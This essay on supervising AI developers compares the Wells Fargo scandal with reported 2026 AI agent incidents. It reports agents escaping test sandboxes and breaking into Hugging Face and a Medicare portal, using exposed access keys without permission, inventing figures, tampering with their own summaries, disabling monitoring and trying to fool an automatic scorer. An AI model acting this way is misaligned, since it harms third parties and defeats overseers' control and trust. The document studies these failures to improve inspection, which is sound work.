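If an inspector quoted the top row to a developer's managers, the managers would be right to dispute it. But the lower rows do not make the total harmless. If ten types of incident rose together because of one shared fault, the inspector most needs to find that fault. The calculation only shows that the excess is unlikely to be luck. It can't distinguish a general decline in control from one bad week in one environment, so the inspector has to go back and check which entries share a date, model or environment.

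### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers disclosed many incidents in 2026, but in a form that makes them nearly impossible to add up. The largest number comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR report.

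OpenAI has also told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports. It is still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more such activity and expects the search to take months.

The public case reports are far fewer. On 16 September OpenAI published six of them with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In one case an unreleased model wrote notes to itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission to try to look up earnings figures, then invented the figures when that failed. Agents also used a software repository as a message board. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals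 six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an AFP report, notes that none of the six had significant consequences. In October OpenAI disclosed four more serious incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents involving financial, medical, and government* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

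OpenAI's framework is the closest thing in the industry to a public incident register, and parts of it are good. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and publish it. An incident doesn't have to harm anyone or belong to a pattern, so near misses qualify. The framework covers every stage from development to public use. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including any that may require notifying third parties, have no fixed timetable.

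That last track makes counting harder, because the worst incidents are likely to end up in it and to reach the public last. So does the selection of cases for publication. OpenAI says the reports describe individual instances and should not be taken to show how often misalignment occurs, which is fair, but outsiders still don't know how often it occurs. An inspector should ask for the whole list of flagged cases, including those the reviewers chose not to publish, and for how long each has been open. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could collate several instances. One of the September cases dated from October 2025.

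Other developers have published less. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed misalignment incidents, months after they happened.

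Anthropic's three and OpenAI's 80 count different things, so they can't be used to compare the two companies. The three are organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, whereas the 80 are occasions on which OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, which may or may not have involved a break-in. The 80 are also described in different ways. The complaint refers to losses of control, but the attorney general's office also called the July attack on Hugging Face "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

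It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The 17,000 wiki posts make up one episode. One of the six September reports covers 27 instances in which a model tampered with its own summaries. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and usually counts as one incident. Depending on the counting rule, the same events could total a dozen or many thousands, so an inspector should record both the number of episodes and the number of acts in each.

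Severity is also missing, apart from occasional labels. In a simple total, a model that uploaded a file in order to cite it counts the same as one that broke into another company's servers. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but these reports go to the authorities, not the public. Misbehaviour with no breach and no measurable harm doesn't fit cleanly into any of these categories, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out about the wiki incident.

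Readers can't judge even a well-defined total of failures without knowing how many runs produced it. Eighty losses of control in ten thousand test runs would be one in 125, which would be alarming. In ten million runs, the rate would be one in 125,000, which might be acceptable or still too high, depending on what the agents did. OpenAI must know at least roughly how many runs it made. METR may soon be able to supply an actual rate for one part of the company's work, the large training run METR is assessing.

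### If detection improves, the count goes up

A developer that searches harder will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. OpenAI's search of its 50 petabytes will almost certainly raise its count in this way. Wells Fargo's managers made a similar point in 2010 when they attributed the high number of complaints to a culture that encouraged complaints. An inspector who treats a higher count as proof of worse behavior will punish the developers with the best monitoring.

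The effect of monitoring changes on the incident count can be partly corrected. The register should record how each incident was found and when the monitoring changed. AI developers have an advantage over banks, because they keep records of what their agents did and can run a new monitor over a sample of old records. If the new monitor finds the same rate of incidents in last year's runs as in this year's, the rise in the count came from the monitor.

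Two independent searches of the same runs also give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. If an automated monitor flags 60 incidents and human reviewers, working separately, find 40, with 20 on both lists, then the monitor caught half of what the reviewers found. Its 60 are therefore probably about half of all the incidents, which makes the total about 120. The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so both searches missed about 40. This assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently. Where agents conceal what they do, both may miss the same incidents, and the real total would then be higher.

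Incidents that outsiders report are a useful check because they depend less on the developer's monitoring. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI acknowledged some of its incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository. As a developer's monitoring improves, the share of incidents that outsiders find first should fall, so if that share stays high while the count rises, better detection is a poor explanation for the rise.

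### Counting may discourage reporting

A harder objection to answer is that if a high count brings trouble, staff and managers have a reason to keep it low, and the easiest way is to record less. The incident count could then be gamed, as the bank's funding rate was. California's lawsuit has probably strengthened this incentive. OpenAI gave the state a number larger than any it had published, and the state put it in the introduction to its complaint, which lawyers at other developers will have noticed.

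An inspector can reduce the problem by treating a crossed threshold as a reason to ask questions, never as an offence, and by not setting targets for the number of reports. The inspector should penalise concealment and late reporting. A unit that reports no near misses while similar units report dozens should get an early visit.

Confidentiality also helps, because banks will admit less if they expect their admissions to appear in the newspaper. The bank supervisors therefore had a point in keeping examination results private. Otting refused on those grounds to name the banks where his examiners had found unauthorised accounts. Members of Congress were angry, and one called it a moral hazard. A workable compromise for AI developers would be to publish totals by type and severity, with the denominators, and to keep individual near-miss reports between the developer and its inspectors. Incidents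 that harm outsiders should not be kept confidential, since the people affected need to know.

Some under-reporting will remain whatever the rules are. This is tolerable if it stays fairly steady, because the register can still show trends. The danger is that a developer will report less as things get worse, and the register alone would then show an improvement.

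## Using press reports, lawsuits and whistleblowers as evidence

When staff have a reason to record less, an inspector needs information from outside the firm's own channels. Journalists, victims, plaintiffs and employees who speak to outsiders can provide it. Their reports are hard to use because they arrive at irregular times, often come from people with a grievance, and almost never include the totals needed to work out how common a problem is. The OCC had both press reports and whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo, but did little with them until a city sued the bank.

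### The Los Angeles Times articles

On 3 October 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the bank had fired about 30 branch employees in the Los Angeles region. One of them described forged signatures and accounts opened without customers' knowledge. Another employee said managers sometimes made staff stay late to call friends and relatives if they had not opened enough accounts that day. A second article, on 21 December, described similar practices and cited lawsuits in which California employees claimed the bank had forced them to work unpaid overtime, in some cases to meet sales targets.

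Treasury OIG asked the examiners when they had learned of the October article, but the examiners could not find any record of it. They did, however, discuss the December article with the bank's managers in January 2014. Their risk summary for that quarter noted that the article had initially done some harm to the bank's reputation and had prompted managers to revise the sales model. The examiners treated the article as bad publicity, although it was also evidence about what was happening to customers.

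That same month the OCC sent the bank a letter about an examination from the previous year. Examiners had taken a high-level look at the pay scheme for branch staff and found nothing that would encourage aggressive selling. The OCC reviewers pointed out in 2017 that the letter came after two newspaper articles that described aggressive selling in detail, and that the next examination of this area began more than a year later.

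Officials told the auditors that articles of this kind about banks are common, that the press often lacks all the facts, and that the OCC seldom changes course because of press allegations. That attitude is reasonable in general, but here the bank itself had confirmed the central fact, that it had fired about 30 people for cheating to meet their sales goals. The examiners could have asked for the records of those cases and tested a sample of accounts in the same branches without having to trust a journalist.

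The OCC responded to the newspaper's report by adding a review of sales practices to its plan for fiscal 2015, which began in October 2014, and it carried out the examination in February 2015. When the city sued in May 2015, the OCC acted at once, although the city alleged much the same things as the newspaper had. It acted faster partly because the February examination had already found a weakness. The suit was also public and official, so the OCC could hardly leave it for the next planning cycle, but that did not make the city's allegations any more likely to be true than the newspaper's.

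### Fourteen whistleblower cases

Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's customer unit passed 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices to the division that supervises large banks. The OCC's reviewers found no documents for eight of them in that division's filing system. Someone may have looked into those eight cases, but nobody could show it afterwards.

The OCC's three separate filing systems made follow-up harder. The reviewers thought the customer unit had done its part properly by logging the cases and sending them to both the lawyers and the supervisors. But the supervisors had no reliable procedure for researching a case, recording the result, or comparing it with other cases.

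Fourteen cases in four and a half years is also very few compared with the 667 sales complaints that the bank's EthicsLine received in 2009 alone. Writing to a federal agency usually takes an employee more effort than calling a company hotline, so examiners had good reason to read these 14 closely, and doing so would not have taken long.

The OCC changed how it handled whistleblower complaints after the scandal. From September 2016, staff took detailed accounts by telephone instead of directing callers to an online form. One office took over tracking the cases in May 2017, and its system has since also notified the OCC staff who deal with the inspector general. The responsible units have 30 days to close a case, and officials told the auditors that they close most cases in that time.

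A deadline for closing cases is clearly better than none, but a unit can meet it by closing cases without much investigation, just as branch staff met a funding target by moving customers' money around. Somebody should therefore reopen a sample of closed cases each year and check what the unit did.

### A method for handling outside reports

An inspector could handle every outside report in the same few steps. The table applies these steps to the October 2013 article, and its last two rows show what the examiners might have done.

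| Step | The October 2013 article |
|---|---|
| Log the report when it arrives | The examiners had no record of when they read it |
| Rate the source's access | Branch employees, who could see their own branches but not the whole bank |
| Rate the source's motive | A fired employee may want to blame the bank; the bank wanted to show that it had acted |
| Look for a shared origin | The December article concerned apparently the same 30 or so dismissals, but also cited separate lawsuits |
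| Set a deadline for checking | For example, 30 days to test a sample of accounts in the branches concerned |
| Record the outcome | Confirmed, refuted or unresolved, with the reasons |

People tend to give a source's motive too much weight. A fired employee may exaggerate, but the reason for alleging a forgery does not affect whether the signature was forged. Motive should affect how much corroboration an inspector wants before acting against the firm, but it is a poor reason not to check an allegation, especially when it is specific and the records are on site.

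Inspectors usually pay too little attention to what a source had access to. A teller in Pasadena can describe one branch well but knows little about branches in Arizona. An employee who runs an AI developer's monitoring system may know how often agents trigger alerts but not why managers decided to continue testing. Inspectors should record what each source could have seen and treat anything beyond that as hearsay.

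An unresolved report needs to stay on the log. It may mean little by itself, and the next one may concern the same branch.

### What several reports are worth together

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a firm has a widespread problem. Suppose also that a certain kind of report is twice as likely to appear if the problem exists as if it does not. These numbers are easiest to combine as odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and each independent report doubles the first number.

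After one report, the odds are 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. After six independent reports, they are 64 to 19, or 77%. But if the six reports amount to only two independent ones, for example because several journalists interviewed the same two employees, the odds are 4 to 19, or 17%.

An inspector who considers each report separately and finds it unconvincing goes back to 5% every time and never gets to 77%. Counting every article without asking where it came from may instead lead the inspector to 77% when the evidence supports only 17%.

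The assumption that a report is "twice as likely" is the weak point. When OCC officials said that such articles appear about banks all the time, they were in effect claiming that the ratio is close to one, meaning that well-run banks attract these articles almost as often as badly run ones. If the ratio were 1.2, even six independent reports would raise the probability only to about 14%. The officials may have been right about articles that complain of sales pressure, since most large banks have employees who feel pressed to sell. The ratio should be higher for a specific claim about forged signatures, because fewer well-run banks will produce one.

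After the first report, the inspector can test a sample of accounts instead of waiting for more reports. If the result is ten times as likely when the problem is widespread as when it is not, the probability that it is widespread rises from 9.5% to 51%. Three more independent reports would raise it slightly less.

A check is worth making when the probability of a problem, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of checking. At a probability of 9.5%, the preventable loss needs to be only about eleven times the cost. Wells Fargo's first settlements alone came to $185 million, so one article would very probably have justified spending a few weeks examining account records in Los Angeles.

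### When AI agents break into other organisations

Overseers of AI developers can get evidence from the organisations that an AI agent breaks into, a source that banking inspectors rarely have. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack itself. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

A victim has excellent evidence of what happened on its own servers, because it holds the logs. Its account may also differ from the developer's. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, whereas Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI may have meant only its own customers, in which case the statements could both be true, so an inspector should ask which customers it meant.

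Some victims don't notice that they have been hacked. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

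| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the mailbox | 84 |
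| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies have heard | 92 |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government was angry about OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Anthony Albanese's complaint and reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

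OpenAI had a lot to validate, since its review covered billions of agent runs. But at least 29 days passed between when it recorded the incident and the email. A 29-day delay would just have met the OCC's 30-day limit for closing a whistleblower case, but that limit is too long for warning a victim whose server may still be open to attack. An inspector should set a deadline of a few days for warning anyone affected and a longer one for finding out what happened.

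The Australian government also lost time. The email sat unread for a day and a half, and senior officials heard about it more than a week later. Like the OCC, the government had a mailbox for reports but was slow to get them to the people who needed them.

Nothing in the tabled timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's email. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who monitor its servers, while the Medicare portal was an ageing system. Reports from victims will therefore come mostly from organisations with good security, so an inspector who hears nothing from small firms, schools or old government websites has only weak evidence that agents left them alone.

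### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from their test environment. According to the complaint, agents had gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

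Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations.

The state is suing for unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on either claim.

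OpenAI denies being careless or secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and said it would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office.

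An inspector should assess each claim in the complaint separately. Some repeat what OpenAI has already published, such as its finding in October that internal agents could disable their monitoring. An inspector who has logged that report should not count it again because a lawyer has quoted it. The most valuable item is OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, because a company has little reason to overstate its own failures to a prosecutor. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them.

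The claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety is the weakest evidence, because it is hard to prove or disprove and comes from a party that needs to win its case. The claim about missed warnings is much easier to test, because an evaluator inside the company could ask for the alerts and logs from the weeks before the attack and find out who saw them. OpenAI's defence that other developers have the same problem, even if true, has no bearing on whether its staff missed the warnings, but it is a good reason to inspect those developers too.

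Wells Fargo settled with Los Angeles 16 months after the city sued, and later admitted that the city's allegations were broadly true. That is some reason to take lawsuits seriously, but one accurate lawsuit is weak evidence that the next one is accurate.

Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. An employee could now report concerns about OpenAI to the attorney general, one of several evaluators, or the board's safety committee. Unless these bodies share what they receive, each may get only one or two reports and miss any pattern, which is roughly what happened with the OCC's three filing systems.

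### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its own investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, OpenAI's research leaders describe "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described. They say OpenAI did not dismiss the three for raising safety concerns and has never dismissed anyone for doing so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with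 an outside evaluation group.

The researchers give a very different account. Korbak says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed this access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

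*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives more detail. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site published a story on 1 September about the design of its newest model. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help analyse the attack, of passing on the information. Greenblatt denies it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

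Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. The accounts are also partly compatible, since OpenAI could have had a real leak to investigate and still have treated ordinary contact with evaluators as suspicious.

The effect on the remaining staff matters to an inspector even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. Employees have seen the company dismiss the person who dealt most with outside evaluators, and they do not know what he did wrong. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in the dispute, and Korbak's evidence is second-hand.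 An inspector could test these claims by comparing how many employees approached evaluators before and after October, and by running an anonymous survey.

When staff are afraid to report problems, their silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Assume the same 5% prior and, for simplicity, that nobody reports a problem that does not exist. If staff would report a real problem 80% of the time, hearing nothing lowers its probability to about 1%. If fear cuts that reporting rate to 20%, hearing nothing lowers the probability only to about 4%. An inspector who hears no complaints from frightened staff should therefore rely more on logs and training records.

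### Legal protection for staff who speak out

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. They also stress that retaliation is hard to prove. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

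A bill to fill the gap, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or an AI violation. Violations include a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

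California's AI transparency law includes whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that they are narrower than the bill's sponsors advertised because late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Wells Fargo also faced claims of retaliation. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a manager from the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank had dismissed him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud by two of his bankers to his superiors and an ethics hotline. The bank disputed the order. Treasury OIG's audit does not cover retaliation, but if employees feared it, even hundreds of EthicsLine complaints would understate the problem.

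The manager had two advantages over the OpenAI researchers. He had reported suspected crimes, which the law clearly covers, and a federal agency could investigate his dismissal and order a remedy. The order still took about seven years. The researchers' complaints were mostly about losing the ability to monitor AI models, which is not a crime. Korbak's contacts were with a private non-profit, so a law that protects reports to the government might not cover him.

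The evaluators' contracts could provide some protection sooner. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and Anthropic has already partly done this. When it agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. A contract could also bar the developer from punishing anyone who follows such rules, and require it to show its evidence, in confidence, to an independent board committee before dismissing an employee who works with evaluators. With such a clause, OpenAI could have kept the personnel details private, and someone other than its own investigators would have seen the case against the three researchers.

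## Testing management's explanation and finding the cause

Inspectors who notice a pattern normally ask managers about it, and the managers usually have an explanation. On 13 January 2010, OCC examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank, about some 700 whistleblower cases of incentive gaming. According to the OCC's reviewers, she replied that the number was high mainly because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank investigated and dealt with. She added that the bank capped incentive pay in the branches at 10% to 20% of total cash pay to keep motivation in check.

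### Tolstedt's answer and its rival

Her answer was plausible. Employees who trust a hotline report more, and a bank of that size with no complaints would have been more worrying. The bank could also point to the people it had dismissed as a sign that it took complaints seriously.

But she had called the complaints valid, which meant that employees really had gamed the incentive plan, so 700 valid complaints would be a bad sign however good the hotline was. Her answer explained why the bank heard about the cheating but not why employees cheated. The cap on incentive pay didn't explain that either, because employees who fear for their jobs have a reason to cheat that is unrelated to bonuses.

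The obvious rival explanation was that the sales goals were pushing many employees to cheat. Records that the bank held, or could easily have collected, should look different depending on which explanation is right:

| Record | If good reporting explains the number | If sales goals explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints by subject | High for every subject | High mainly for sales |
| Complaints over the years | Level off once staff know the hotline | Keep rising while the goals are hard to meet |
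| Complaints by branch | Unrelated to the branch's sales target | More where targets are hardest to meet |
| New accounts that customers never use | Few | Many |
| Calls to a sample of customers with new accounts | Nearly all asked for the account | A noticeable share did not |

The records of account use and the calls to customers would have been the most useful evidence, because neither depends on how willing employees are to complain. The examiners already had complaints broken down by subject, and gaming was the most common subject in their assessments from 2010 to 2012. This supports the sales goals as the cause but doesn't prove it, since a bank with a large sales force will always get many complaints about sales.

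Management would have found it harder to explain away the history of the complaints. Paul, Weiss' *OCC Takes Unprecedented Enforcement Actions Against Eight Former Wells Fargo Executives* (2020), a law firm's summary of the charges, describes a 2004 internal report showing that allegations of gaming had risen by 979% over four years and the resulting dismissals by 962%. Better reporting alone could produce such a rise only if employees had become more than ten times as likely to report a case, which means they had reported fewer than one in ten at the start. EthicsLine opened only in 2004, so it can explain at most the last part of the increase.

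The examiners made none of these checks. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had required an analysis from the bank or looked for the root cause, the shared condition that produces a whole group of failures. Within nine months of hearing Tolstedt's explanation, the examiners had a better one, which they also didn't test. By the end of September 2010 they were attributing the complaints to the cross-selling incentives, and they wrote that they knew of no assessment of the risks of the eight-product goal.

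### "Reasonable and unrehearsed"

Examiners later told Treasury OIG that the managers' explanations had "seemed reasonable and unrehearsed", and that the bank's solid reputation had given them confidence in those explanations. Sounding unrehearsed is a poor test, because good liars and people who believe a wrong explanation also sound that way. A good reputation is a fair reason to start with a low probability of trouble, but it isn't a reason to dismiss later evidence. Wells Fargo's reputation also came partly from the misconduct itself. The OCC alleged in 2020 that the unauthorised accounts had inflated the bank's cross-selling figures and helped its share price.

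The OCC's review does not show that Tolstedt was lying in 2010. But by 2015, some Community Bank leaders were playing down the problem to examiners, as the bank admitted in 2020.

The OCC's charges give the details, though as allegations. According to Paul, Weiss, the division's risk officer told examiners that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals and that she did not hear about pressure from bankers at all. A May 2015 memo, also sent to the OCC, described the misconduct as "outlier behavior". It left out the number of products sold without consent, although the chief executive had told Tolstedt to include it. Fortune's *Even the Watchdog Overseeing Wells Fargo Blew It* (2017) reports that Tolstedt's lawyer said others were making her a scapegoat for wider problems at the bank. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination in 2023.

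Examiners could have tested several of these statements without deciding whether anyone was lying. They could have checked the statement "Nobody loses their job for missing sales goals" against personnel files. In early 2014 the bank's managers told examiners that they were dealing with the problem through proactive monitoring. The OCC later alleged that the bank had paused this monitoring after the *Los Angeles Times* articles and did not resume it until about July 2014. If that is right, examiners who asked for the previous month's monitoring results would have learned that there were none.

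### Reviewing a process and testing transactions

An inspector can review a hotline's process by reading its procedures and asking whether someone logs, investigates and closes each case. The inspector can also do transaction testing, which means taking a sample of complaints, finding the accounts they concern and checking what happened to the customers. Process reviews are cheaper, cover the whole firm and can find a weakness before it hurts anyone, so every supervisor of a large bank needs them.

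But a process can work well at a firm that is doing badly. EthicsLine was in some ways a good hotline, since employees used it, investigators looked into the complaints, and the bank dismissed people. Examiners who asked only whether the hotline worked were likely to be reassured, because they weren't considering what the callers were complaining about.

In July 2010 the OCC examined the bank's management of fraud risk, including its whistleblower programme. An examiner read 14 EthicsLine referrals from all types of case, found no problem with the data or with how the bank had resolved them, and rated the handling of cases satisfactory. The OCC's letter did not mention that gaming was the largest category. In 2011 examiners dropped a planned review of the whistleblower process because the 2010 examination had covered it. In 2017 the OCC's reviewers could not find a record of the 14 files,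 so they could not check how many had concerned sales.

The 2013 examination of the Community Bank was supposed to go further and include transaction testing of complaints. But the bank was late in providing its notes on customers' cases, and the examiners were short of staff, so they tested neither the customers' complaints nor the employees' allegations. They also didn't read the EthicsLine reports on the subject. In their letter of January 2014, they found no fault with the pay scheme but admitted that they had not tested the allegations. Examiners who can't get the records in time should keep the question open, state in the letter that they don't know the answer, and treat the delay as a finding.

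Even when examiners finally looked at sales practices in February 2015, the examiner responsible for complaints mostly met with the division's managers and asked clarifying questions. The OCC concluded that oversight of complaints was satisfactory, although it still had an open MRA on complaint management.

Examiners had classified sales practices as low risk, and they told Treasury OIG that they knew of no guidance for reviewing low-risk areas. But the OCC's handbook called for periodic transaction testing of key controls even where examiners considered the risk low.

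### How many files are enough?

Suppose a bank has mishandled a share *p* of its complaint files and an inspector draws *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no mishandled file is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5% and the inspector draws 14 files, the chance of missing the fault is 0.95^14, or 49%. With 59 files it falls to 5%.

Fourteen clean files are therefore weak evidence that the bank handled its files properly. Even if it had mishandled 19% of them, a random sample of 14 would come out clean about one time in twenty.

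For rare faults, the sample needed to find at least one case 95% of the time is roughly 3/*p*:

| Share of faulty cases | Chance that 14 random cases miss the fault | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 59 |
| 1 in 47 (Wells Fargo accounts that the outside firm flagged) | 74% | 140 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | about 30,000 |

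These figures assume random selection. The OCC's 14 files were a "judgmental" sample, meaning the examiner chose them. An inspector who picks suspicious files may find a fault much faster than one who picks at random, but can't infer from them how common the fault is. The figures also assume that inspectors recognise a fault when they see it. If they notice only half of the mishandled files, the required sample rises from 59 files to about 120.

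The last row is the difficult one for AI. If one agent run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, an inspector needs about 30,000 random runs to have a good chance of seeing an example, and the record of a single run can be longer than a shelf of books. The inspector can have software read the runs, or can sample where trouble is more likely. If the rate in some group of runs is 1 in 100, about 300 runs from that group are enough. Choosing the group requires an idea of what causes the fault, and the inspector should also sample some runs outside the group in case that idea is wrong.

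### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had deliberately turned off some safeguards and ran the agents in environments that were supposed to be separate from each other and from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents left messages for one another in a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and used login details that other people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

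OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The alerts and messages from those two days should show which account is right.

The early explanation was that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. After working through the agents' written reasoning, METR and Redwood researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed instead to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

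The order of events supports them. Within hours of setting up their main message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as answers, so they had little need to steal any. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code, and they wanted to fool that check. OpenAI had apparently never built one. A developer who thought the agents wanted answers would hide the answers better, which would have done little to stop them.

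OpenAI attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task outside it. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join.

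If a rare coincidence were the whole cause, similar behaviour should be hard to find elsewhere, but OpenAI's own report describes plenty of it. In May, during ordinary training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed tried to break through its restrictions, and other agents began leaving each other notes. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model, and was sometimes rewarded. The coincidence may explain why this tendency led to an attack on Hugging Face that week, but not the tendency itself. OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario", which is uncomfortably close to the language of the Wells Fargo memo, but it published the evidence against that description, whereas the memo omitted such evidence.

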